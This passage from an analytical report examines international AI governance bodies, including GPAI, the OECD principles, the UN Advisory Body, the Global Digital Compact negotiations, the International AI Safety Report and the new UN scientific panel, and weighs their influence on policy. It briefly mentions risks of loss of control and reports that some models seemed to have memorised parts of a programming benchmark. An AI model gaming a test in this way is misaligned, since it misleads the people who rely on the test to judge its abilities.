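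The merger gives GPAI's experts direct access to the officials who draft OECD recommendations. If their main problem was having no decision to inform, their influence should grow. So far the partnership's stated role has changed little. GPAI (2026) plans to turn shared principles into "policy-relevant knowledge and practical tools".

Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could ruin the chances of better proposals. GPAI's disappointing record did not have that effect, perhaps because few people noticed it. The UN still created its own scientific panel a year after the merger.

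### Shared wording and changed conduct

Colorado's 2024 AI law also defines AI in wording close to the OECD's, so a company that sells software there and in Europe can largely rely on one list of its AI systems. But governments can agree on what AI is and coordinate very little else. The EU bans some uses outright, while Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination.

The OECD Principles commit governments to more than a definition does, but they are so general that governments can interpret them to fit existing policy. Smuha noted in 2019 that they do not explain what following them would involve. China and the United States both backed the G20's version without having to change a law or stop using a system, so their endorsement did little to build trust between them. The OECD has since introduced a voluntary framework under which AI developers at least report on their practices.

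The EU group's wording is more likely to change what companies do, because legislators attached penalties to it. But the main requirements for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, more than seven years after the guidelines, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. On the four-level scale, the OECD and EU groups clearly influenced wording and probably changed some decisions about what the law would contain, but there is little evidence yet that either changed conduct.

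Countries that wanted to restrain dangerous AI development together would also need a narrower category than the shared definition, which covers spam filters as well as the most advanced models. The AI Act creates one by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that none of the three expert groups supplied. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, especially as developers learn to do more with less of it, but developers can at least calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold.

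## The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023 to 2024

The OECD, EU and GPAI groups each worked for a minority of the world's governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI to advise on how the world should govern the technology. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body counted how many countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI and the OECD and G20 principles. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The count left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which almost every country had accepted, so it overstated the gap in participation.

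### Members, consultations and reports

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 but did not set one up until October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. A call for experts that August drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the body's slides. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries, and they first met online on 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley summit.

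Members served as individuals, but some held government posts and others worked for companies that make AI. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika of Google. The other members included Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was also a member, and his office provided the staff.

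The body's terms of reference asked for a first report within about two months and a second by the end of August 2024. The second could include detailed plans for a new international AI agency. In December 2023, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* described a "global governance deficit". It set out the functions that institutions would have to perform, from scientific assessment to holding countries to agreed rules, but did not propose particular institutions.

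The body then held 18 topical discussions with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. It published its final report on 19 September 2024. No government had to approve the text, and the body's members did not have to endorse every point in it.

### Seven recommendations and the Global Digital Compact

Governments were already negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on the internet, data and AI. Sweden and Zambia led the talks and circulated a first draft in early April 2024. World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September, three days after the Advisory Body's final report came out.

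| Advisory Body's recommendation | April 2024 draft of the Compact | Compact as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A panel reporting every six months | A panel, with details to follow | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | A yearly dialogue | A dialogue alongside existing UN meetings | Adopted with changes |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to cooperate | A similar call | Left out |
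| Network of training and computing centres | Partnerships for training | Partnerships for training | Left out |
| Global fund for AI | A fund of $100 million | A request for financing options | Reduced to a study |
| Framework for AI training data | Shared definitions and standards for data in general | Further talks on data in general | Delayed and broadened |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for all digital technology | A request for a proposal for such an office | Adopted in a broader form |

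Revisions to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* kept the scientific panel but narrowed its task. In the first draft, the panel would also have given "early warning" where necessary and helped to develop definitions of AI and methods of assessing it. The text of 15 May no longer included early warning, but added measures for reducing risks. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* noted that the definitions, methods and risk measures had also been removed by 26 June. The aim of promoting "scientific consensus" had become one of promoting "scientific understanding".

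The Compact's final wording commits governments to a panel that promotes understanding "through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". Losing the definitions may matter most, because the OECD group's most widely reused output was a definition. The Advisory Body had also wanted short quarterly reports on how AI could support development and special reports on new risks, but the Compact's commitment includes neither. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by resolution 79/325.

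The same resolution created the Global Dialogue. In the May draft, governments had replaced it with an "International Contact Group" of officials responsible for AI safety, but they returned to a dialogue in June. The Advisory Body had wanted countries to use the meetings to report serious AI incidents voluntarily. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the Dialogue is a discussion forum whose chairs write summaries.

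The proposal for a global fund was weakened the most. The Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including donated services. An existing UN fund for development raised only $57.7 million in 2023, and companies had given it a total of $83,155 since 2017. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* records that governments asked what a new fund would add. The May draft of the compact kept the $100 million target, but the June draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), included a fund without an amount. In September governments asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options".

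Guterres submitted a report on those options in July 2025. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a web page that tracks the commitment, now marks it "Completed". This is accurate because governments had asked only for a report, but the report has not helped countries that need computing power.

The technology envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Advisory Body had wanted a single office to be the "glue" between all its proposals, but this office runs the Global Dialogue jointly with two UN agencies and Guterres's own staff. In 2025 the UN's telecommunications agency and other standards organisations partly revived the standards exchange outside the Compact by launching a searchable database of AI standards, which does one of the three jobs the Advisory Body intended for the exchange.

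The last stage of the negotiations was tense and mostly private. On 11 July the chairs put the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. More than ten countries objected during the process, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Global Radar's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the EU, the United States and the G77 group of developing countries among the objectors. A fourth revision, almost identical to the third, failed in the same way in late August, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024).

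### Whether the Advisory Body caused these outcomes

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, the Advisory Body's former research lead, credits it with a large role. In Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, she writes that two of the Advisory Body's final recommendations went into the Compact, and she describes the UN Panel as the culmination of work that the Advisory Body began. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) gives a similar sequence of events.

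The dates do not support this account, at least for the final report. The first draft of the Compact, in April, already included the panel, the dialogue, the fund and an office, more than five months before the Advisory Body published its recommendations. Governments kept the panel and the dialogue, asked for a proposal for the office and reduced the fund to a study. The other three recommendations had no equivalent institution in the April draft, and governments did not add one for any of them. So a proposal's presence in the April draft predicted its success better than the Advisory Body's support did. There are only seven cases, and the final report may have come too late to add anything.

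The interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, is more likely to have influenced the Compact, because it came out before the drafting began. The April draft had the objective of governing AI and other new technologies "for humanity", which echoes the report's title. The first function listed in the report was to assess the "future directions and implications of AI", a phrase that reappeared in the May draft and stayed in the Compact. The Advisory Body also briefed governments on 25 March, about a week before the first draft.

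The Compact negotiations could also have influenced the Advisory Body. The envoy's office staffed the Advisory Body and also worked on the Compact. It ran a public consultation on the negotiations in August 2024, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4*. The Advisory Body's members could therefore easily have learned what governments were likely to accept. Their final report proposed holding the dialogue "on the margins of existing meetings", which was almost the same wording that governments had been discussing since May.

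The idea of a scientific panel was older than both the Advisory Body and the Compact, going back at least to the proposal that became GPAI. Consultations on the Compact began in February 2023, eight months before the Advisory Body was created. Governments would probably have agreed on a UN panel and some kind of regular meeting even without the Advisory Body.

The Advisory Body most likely added wording and a degree of legitimacy. Its members came from every region, including China and Russia, which may have reassured governments that distrusted panels run by rich countries, though only negotiators' accounts could confirm that. On the four-level scale, it clearly reached the second level, use in wording and agendas. The Compact also cites the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund by name, but governments had weakened that proposal the most. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level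 Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) states only that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact, which seems about right.

### Why new institutions were easier to agree on than limits

None of the seven recommendations would restrict what a country or company may do with AI. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to design an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but it decided not to. Its final report says that the case for such an agency "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Members concentrated on what governments could achieve within a year.

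A limit on AI development places an immediate burden on countries, mainly the few that lead the field. Governments adopted the Compact by consensus, so any of those countries could have held it up. A panel places very little burden on them, and it offers seats and a regular meeting to the 118 countries that had no part in earlier initiatives. Governments that want strict rules can hope the panel will argue for them, and governments that want none can cite the panel as a reason to wait. A government can also support a panel without trusting its rivals, which mutual restraint would require.

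Governments could also postpone the difficult decisions about the panel and the dialogue. The Compact committed them to negotiate the composition and rules of both during the following year but did not create either, so a delegation with doubts could agree in September 2024 and raise its objections in the negotiations.

The fund shows that cost separates the proposals that fared well from those that did not. It too was an institution that imposed no limits on anyone, but it fared badly because somebody would have had to pay for it. Agreements that cost little can still be worthwhile if they lead to stronger ones. The Advisory Body's report gives the example of chemical weapons. Governments moved from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to a comprehensive ban in 1993, but that took more than ninety years and two world wars.

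The report describes three circumstances in which governments might need an agency with real powers: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, any sign of "superintelligence", and the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state. It does not explain how anyone would measure these things or who would decide that the agency was needed. The same passage warns that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, their response may come too late. This is a good argument against the report's own decision to leave the agency for later. In the meantime, the only safeguard the report offers is continued scientific assessment and discussion.

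### Criticisms and replies

A United Nations press release (2024) called the Advisory Body the world's "most representative expert group", but Guterres had the final say over who joined, and his own envoy sat on it. Some members, including one co-chair, came from companies with a direct interest in the outcome. Supporters of including industry usually argue that outsiders know too little about advanced AI, and the ozone treaty's technology panel did well with industry experts. But that panel has detailed disclosure rules, whereas the Advisory Body's published terms of reference contain no rule on conflicts of interest.

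The Advisory Body's consultations reached many countries but were less balanced than its membership. In May 2024 the envoy's office asked experts about AI risks and received 348 replies from people of 68 nationalities. Half of the respondents were from the UN's group of Western countries. Americans made up 21 per cent of respondents and Chinese experts 4 per cent. The office invited people mainly through its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, though it also sought out experts from neglected regions. The answers are a useful collection of views, but they do not represent the views of experts worldwide.

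The Advisory Body could be criticised for working both too quickly and too slowly. It covered topics ranging from farm data to nuclear inspections in less than eleven months, and still missed its August deadline. In April, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2024) was not convinced that proposals such as the panel and the fund would meet expectations, and wanted a thorough discussion of the reasons for each. It was criticising the draft Compact, but the Advisory Body's final report does not fully address the criticism. A slower process would have missed the Compact, but finishing earlier might have made the report more useful, because by September even an excellent argument for a standards exchange had almost no chance of changing the Compact's text.

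Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that had supported the Advisory Body's work, was disappointed for another reason. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), it complained that the final report had abandoned the interim report's method of deciding what the world needs before choosing institutions, and it called the result "piecemeal". It also feared that a central office, probably in New York, would give outside groups less access than the UN's existing scattered forums. The Advisory Body answered that one office would cost less than several, and that the AI office would work with these forums without replacing them. The charge of lost ambition is harder to answer, because the interim report's functions had included monitoring risks and holding countries to account, and the final report left these tasks to an agency that might never exist.

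The Advisory Body also paid little attention to how well the institutions it used as models had worked, the gap that the study of seventeen mechanisms tried to fill. It did better in its final report than in the interim one, acknowledging that no existing scientific panel would suit AI perfectly and that an early plan to pool nuclear fuel had failed. It also drew four lessons from past institutions, but only from well-known ones that had survived, such as the climate panel, CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It drew none from GPAI, the closest precedent, which the report mentions only as a future partner.

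The lessons also fit the recommendations poorly. The report praises the UN's aviation agency for safety standards that countries enforce by restricting access to their markets. It also praises the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, for having members review one another and making non-compliance embarrassing. It credits the atomic energy agency with inspections backed by the threat of Security Council action. All three have ways to check what countries do and impose consequences for violations, but none of the seven recommendations includes such a mechanism.

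## The International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

A few days after the UN's Advisory Body first met, governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a scientific report on the most advanced AI systems. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* counts the project among the summit's main ambitions, intended to strengthen the study of these systems' risks and build consensus about them. Unlike GPAI, the Safety Report had a narrow subject and a summit to report to, and one government provided most of its staff.

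### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. The writers may use high-quality research that has not been peer reviewed, because so much AI research is published without peer review. They must stay neutral on policy.

Each participating country nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice for each report. The chair tries to reach agreement with members on the content, but he decides if they cannot agree. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Governments can therefore comment and dissent in public, but they have no veto. A UK government press release said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the rules, but Britain left out the IPCC's line-by-line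 approval.

The nominees have varied backgrounds. For the January 2025 report, Canada chose its chief science adviser, the United States an official from the Commerce Department, and Japan an executive from Sony. After publication, members will also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for the government, runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. The UK government promised in its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) to keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a permanent home, and said that neither industry nor government had influenced the content. The writers formally had full discretion, but the secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates the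 resulting edits and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. British officials therefore have more opportunity to affect the wording than those of any other country, although this doesn't show that they have misused it.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

| | Interim report | First full report | Second full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
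| Summit | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
| Contributors | 75 experts | 96 experts | Over 100 experts |
| Main text | About 85 pages | About 215 pages | About 150 pages |
| Risks covered | Broad range | Broad range | "Emerging risks" only |
| Companies as reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |

The writers had about six months for the interim report. Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* that he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invited them to send evidence for the next edition. An appendix contains two notes of dissent, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that this would make policymakers take the report less seriously. He also wanted more on human rights, on AI's effects on education and democracy, and on how regulation could reduce the risks.

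The first full report added material on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and on gaps in the evidence. Work on the text ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any previous model's in programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note to the *International AI Safety Report* reminding readers that AI had advanced since the text was finished. He admitted that he had not expected one of the results so soon. The report was therefore already out of date on an important point when it was published, eight weeks after work on the text ended.

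Bengio and his team responded with Key Updates, shorter reports between the full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. Their first update, in October 2025, focused on capabilities. It reported that the best models solved more than 60 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. The update also warned that some models seemed to have memorised parts of the test. A second update in November, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

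For the 2026 edition, Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. The report no longer had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio explained in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN Panel, which he also co-chairs, could cover broader concerns. The new edition also used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show policymakers a range of possible outcomes.

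This edition also became outdated quickly. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but this is still a large change in ten months.

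### What the summits did with it

Bengio's team published each of the three editions less than three weeks before the summit it was prepared for. The interim report appeared four days before the Seoul summit opened, and the first full report 12 days before the Paris summit. Diplomats usually settle most of a declaration before leaders arrive, so they had little time to use the published text. Panel members had seen drafts months earlier and could have briefed their negotiators, but there is no public record of how often they did.

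In Seoul, governments agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks of an AI system would become severe, and planned to define them in Paris. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing such risks. Both steps fit the interim report's concerns, but they came out of the same diplomatic effort as the report, and the companies had negotiated their promises before the report was published.

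The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* found few concrete actions in the declaration: a platform for AI in the public interest, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. The first full report had also covered the environment and jobs, but none of these actions dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the risks that had led governments to commission the report.

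JD Vance, the American vice president, told the other leaders that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported that he also warned that regulation could kill the industry. The United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain did not sign it either, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

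The summit series had been renamed from "Safety Summit" to "Action Summit" to "Impact Summit" by the time it reached New Delhi in February 2026. In a foreword to the second full report, a British minister wrote that the summit would showcase the report. In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw praised the report's coverage of model evaluations and danger thresholds. He also tied AI safety to fair access to computing power and data, which was a higher priority for many of the countries attending.

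The summits were part of a wider shift away from safety. Lawfare describes the G7's position on AI as moving from early enthusiasm to concern about safety and back to prosperity. The EU decided in 2026 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Governments might have lost interest in safety even faster without the Safety Report. But the report had little visible effect on what the summits decided, even though it had most of the conditions that GPAI lacked, including a date and an audience of ministers. Summits can choose a new theme each year, so they do not oblige governments to respond to the previous year's findings.

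### California, Brussels and Beijing

The Safety Report's best-documented influence is in California. In September 2024 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. He then asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their June 2025 report on frontier AI policy cites the Safety Report, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, had also worked on the Safety Report. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

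Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that SB 53's incident provisions draw on both the Californian report and the Safety Report. Their paper, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarises a July 2026 Brookings discussion among policy specialists. The Safety Report is clearly linked to the law through the Californian experts, but it is unclear how much it added. SB 1047, introduced three months before the interim report came out, had already included safety protocols and incident reporting, so California would probably have passed a similar law anyway. The Safety Report most likely supplied evidence and vocabulary, which is the second level of influence.

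The Californian case also suggests how an international assessment can inform a decision. Newsom had vetoed one bill and needed a basis for another, so his experts had a specific question to answer. They could take what they needed from a document written for no particular audience.

The Safety Report's influence on EU policy is hard to separate from that of its contributors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Safety Report has dedicated sections on all of these except radiological and nuclear weapons. But the Act's preamble had already named similar dangers in June 2024, so the code's drafters did not need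 another source.

The Safety Report and the code overlapped more clearly in their people than in their texts. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the Safety Report's first two editions, was a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the Safety Report, chaired another group. This resembles the route Haas emphasised, in which experts carry their understanding of a problem from one institution to another. But the Commission might have chosen Bengio for his scientific reputation even if he had never chaired the Safety Report.

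The evidence from China is thinner. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) "appear in Chinese AI law", but the published summary does not name the participants or the law. China's official AI safety governance framework, revised in September 2025, also has three categories (risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and wider effects on society). The two sets are similar but not the same, and this is an obvious way to divide the risks. Chinese officials had access to the Safety Report, since China has a nominee on the panel and Britain published a Chinese summary. China Daily reported on the 2026 edition, but that does not show that officials used the report in making policy.

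The same participants thought international forums were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because the Safety Report and the UN Panel's first report had covered similar issues. Because the same person chaired one and co-chaired the other, the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups.

Researchers and campaigners use the Safety Report too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relies on it in proposing a treaty that would let inspectors pause the development of dangerous models. The paper's abstract quotes the report's phrase "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" as the view of leading experts, but the paper doesn't mention until its introduction that experts disagree about how likely this is. Such citations don't count on the four-level scale, which concerns officials, but they show how easily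 a finding can be repeated without its qualifications.

There is no good evidence that the Safety Report has changed conduct, the fourth level. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but many of them had already promised in Seoul to do so. Without the Safety Report, governments would still have had company publications, academic reviews and their own institutes' test results, but no regular assessment of advanced AI involving nominees from both China and, until 2026, the United States.

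### The missing American nominee

An official from the US Commerce Department was still on the panel in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts nominees from 29 countries, one fewer than the year before, because the United States is no longer included. Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason. It may have disliked the content, but a month earlier it had ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, so the decision may have had little to do with AI.

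The United States' refusal had little effect on the text. The Safety Report doesn't need government approval, so no government can delay it by objecting. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write it. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have delayed the summary by objecting to individual sentences before leaving.

The political damage was greater, because a government that publicly backs a joint report gives its rivals some sign that it takes the danger seriously. Nominating a panel member was already a weak signal, because nominees do not commit their governments to anything. Now China sends that signal but the United States does not. A Chinese official who wanted to argue for restraint would find it harder to cite the Safety Report as common ground with the United States.

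### Scope, company evidence and the chair's views

The narrower scope in 2026 went against what several critics had asked for. Seoighe had wanted more on society and rights. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected to the whole approach. He researches system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in organisations and human behaviour as well as in machines. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argued that the first full report treated safety mainly as a property of AI models and looked mainly for technical fixes. A reliable hospital chatbot, for example, could still be dangerous if overworked staff had no time to notice its rare mistakes.

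Dobbe also complained that the writers had not explained how they chose their list of risks or whether it was complete. He called safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, since nobody can foresee all the hazards of a system that people can use for almost anything. That conclusion is too strong if "safe" means an acceptable level of risk. People also use electricity for almost anything, and engineers have made it fairly safe. But his complaint about the selection of risks was fair, because governments that rely on the report may overlook the risks it omits.

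The 2026 edition partly addresses his criticism. It replaces the first full report's chapter on "technical approaches to risk management" with a broader one, which includes sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. The edition also lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. To explain the choice of risks, Bengio cited extensive consultation and the Bletchley Declaration, which had singled out dangers at the frontier of AI. This explains the general focus, but not why each risk was included or left out.

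Dependence on company evidence is a more difficult problem. The interim report puts an asterisk on every source published by an AI company and on preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. Ten of its first 18 references have one, though the proportion in the whole list may be lower because these early references mostly describe particular models. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have also reviewed drafts since the first full report. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer to review the first full report, is not on the 2026 list.

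The writers can reject a company's comments, and the asterisks help readers judge the sources, but neither safeguard helps with evidence that companies do not publish. For example, the second full report relies partly on AI companies' own security analyses to show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, and a company can choose which incidents to publish. Food safety committees also depend on company data, but regulators can at least refuse to approve a product until its maker has done the required studies, a power that Bengio's team lacks.

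Another concern is that Bengio's views could tilt the report. A chair who decides the scope, the writers and the final wording could bias an assessment even if every statement in it is true. Bengio has warned since 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he founded LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears as nonsense.

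The list of contributors is the best evidence against the charge that the International AI Safety Report is one-sided. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will unfold slowly. The report also states repeatedly that experts disagree about loss of control. Every panel member could have dissented from the interim report, but only Seoighe did. Neither full edition has a section for dissenting views.

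The reports still show signs of a tilt toward Bengio's concerns. The interim report's conclusion states that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into addressing AI's risks. Few people would object to that, but the report was not supposed to make policy recommendations. The narrower scope of the 2026 report also fits Bengio's priorities, though there may also be other reasons for it. Adding a co-chair who expects slower progress would be a simple safeguard, and would make the findings more persuasive to people who do not share his fears.

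### The case for several assessments

Many of these criticisms are about things that one assessment cannot do all at once. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) made this argument after a July 2024 workshop, while the UN was still negotiating over its own panel. The paper praised the interim report but noted that the report covered only the risks of advanced AI, involved mostly rich countries, and could not use confidential data.

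Their argument rests on three conflicts. A narrow scope frustrates countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, while a broad one slows the work and creates more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed research is more dependable, but companies often hold the newest information. Scientists work faster without governments, but governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write.

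Pouget and colleagues proposed two assessments. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments involved much as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. The UN could formally request the narrower report and use it as one source among several. Pouget and colleagues warned against closer ties between the two assessments, because a delay in one could then hold up the other, and officials might press the scientists to make the two sets of findings match.

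The annual assessment would need a permanent host. Three candidates were rated for the role, including the network of national AI safety institutes then taking shape.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
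| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network's "strong" rating for resisting political disputes now looks optimistic. Within a year, Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The International Science Council, which brings together national academies and scientific unions, is less exposed to governments but depends heavily on funding for individual projects. Pouget and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary collect data from developers and remove commercial secrets before passing it on. The safety institutes could do this, since some already test models before release.

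The case for dividing the work is convincing but incomplete. The ozone assessments are also split among three panels, although a single treaty connects them. But Pouget and colleagues did not estimate what a second assessment would cost or how many qualified people it would need. GPAI and the OECD competed for the same experts, and GPAI lost. Two assessments might also reach different conclusions, as the two WHO bodies did on glyphosate, and governments could then quote whichever suited them. Kwan Yee Ng and Claire Dennis, who co-wrote the paper, also had a stake in the question. Ng was one of the Safety Report's writers, and Dennis had joined its secretariat by January 2025.

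Governments have followed only part of the advice. The Safety Report remains annual and independent, and its narrower scope leaves more room for the UN. But Britain and Mila still provide the secretariat, nearly three years after governments promised an international project at Bletchley. The UN Panel is also independent and annual, and governments do not approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this design because a purely scientific UN process might cover the gravest risks less fully and still not win governments' commitment. Scientists now produce two fast assessments, but there is no slower one that governments have to agree on.

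## The UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 to 2026

The UN Panel covers a wider range of subjects than the Safety Report and belongs to a much larger group of countries. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments promised to create the panel but did not decide who would sit on it or who would control its text. They negotiated both points in 2025.

### The split over government involvement

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a disagreement with richer countries over government involvement in the Panel. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel so that they could guide its administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which a government might influence the experts.

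Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, which pay for much AI research. They also wanted the UN to provide only administrative support. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations, and that some lobby governments to expand their mandates or interpret the rules to suit themselves.

The richer countries got most of what they wanted. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating a panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals and whose reports don't need government approval. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said their "considerable flexibility" did not mean they had given up their core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the resolution pass, though on the same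 day it cast the only vote against another resolution, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet countries.

During the talks, researchers working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise that would place a council of 40 governments above the experts (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*).

| | UN draft, March 2025 | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
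|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 40 individuals elected by the General Assembly | 40 governments elected by the General Assembly | None |
| Experts | 20, chosen by the Secretary-General | 15 to 20, plus four working groups of the same size | 40, appointed by the General Assembly from the Secretary-General's list |
| Company employees | Not barred, but must disclose interests | Barred from the main committee; up to three in each working group | Not barred |
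| Control of the annual report | Expert committee | Experts write it and governments approve it | Experts |

Under the Oxford proposal, the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 governments, voted to change it. In the climate panel, by contrast, a single determined government can delay agreement on a sentence. The proposal would let any government add a dissenting footnote. If there was no consensus on the whole report, approving it would also take 27 votes, so 14 governments could block approval.

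Richer countries might have resisted such a council because of the same arithmetic. Oweke's bloc makes up about 69 per cent of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would hold about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite any sentence. The risk may have been small in practice, because developing countries disagree among themselves about AI, and Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to have seats.

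Morse and colleagues argued that a report would get more publicity and have more effect on policy if governments supported it. Hughes made a similar claim about the climate panel, but no one has properly tested either claim. Governments gave up that possible benefit in return for speed and independence when they left out a council.

Governments also left the Panel without detailed rules. In the intergovernmental panels on climate change and biodiversity, governments decide how experts handle conflicts of interest, draft reports and settle disagreements. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work these rules out themselves. Oweke attributes the lack of rules to expediency, since governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles.

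### Forty members and a recorded vote

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. They come from all five UN regions. No country has more than two members, and China, Germany and the United States have two each. The members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

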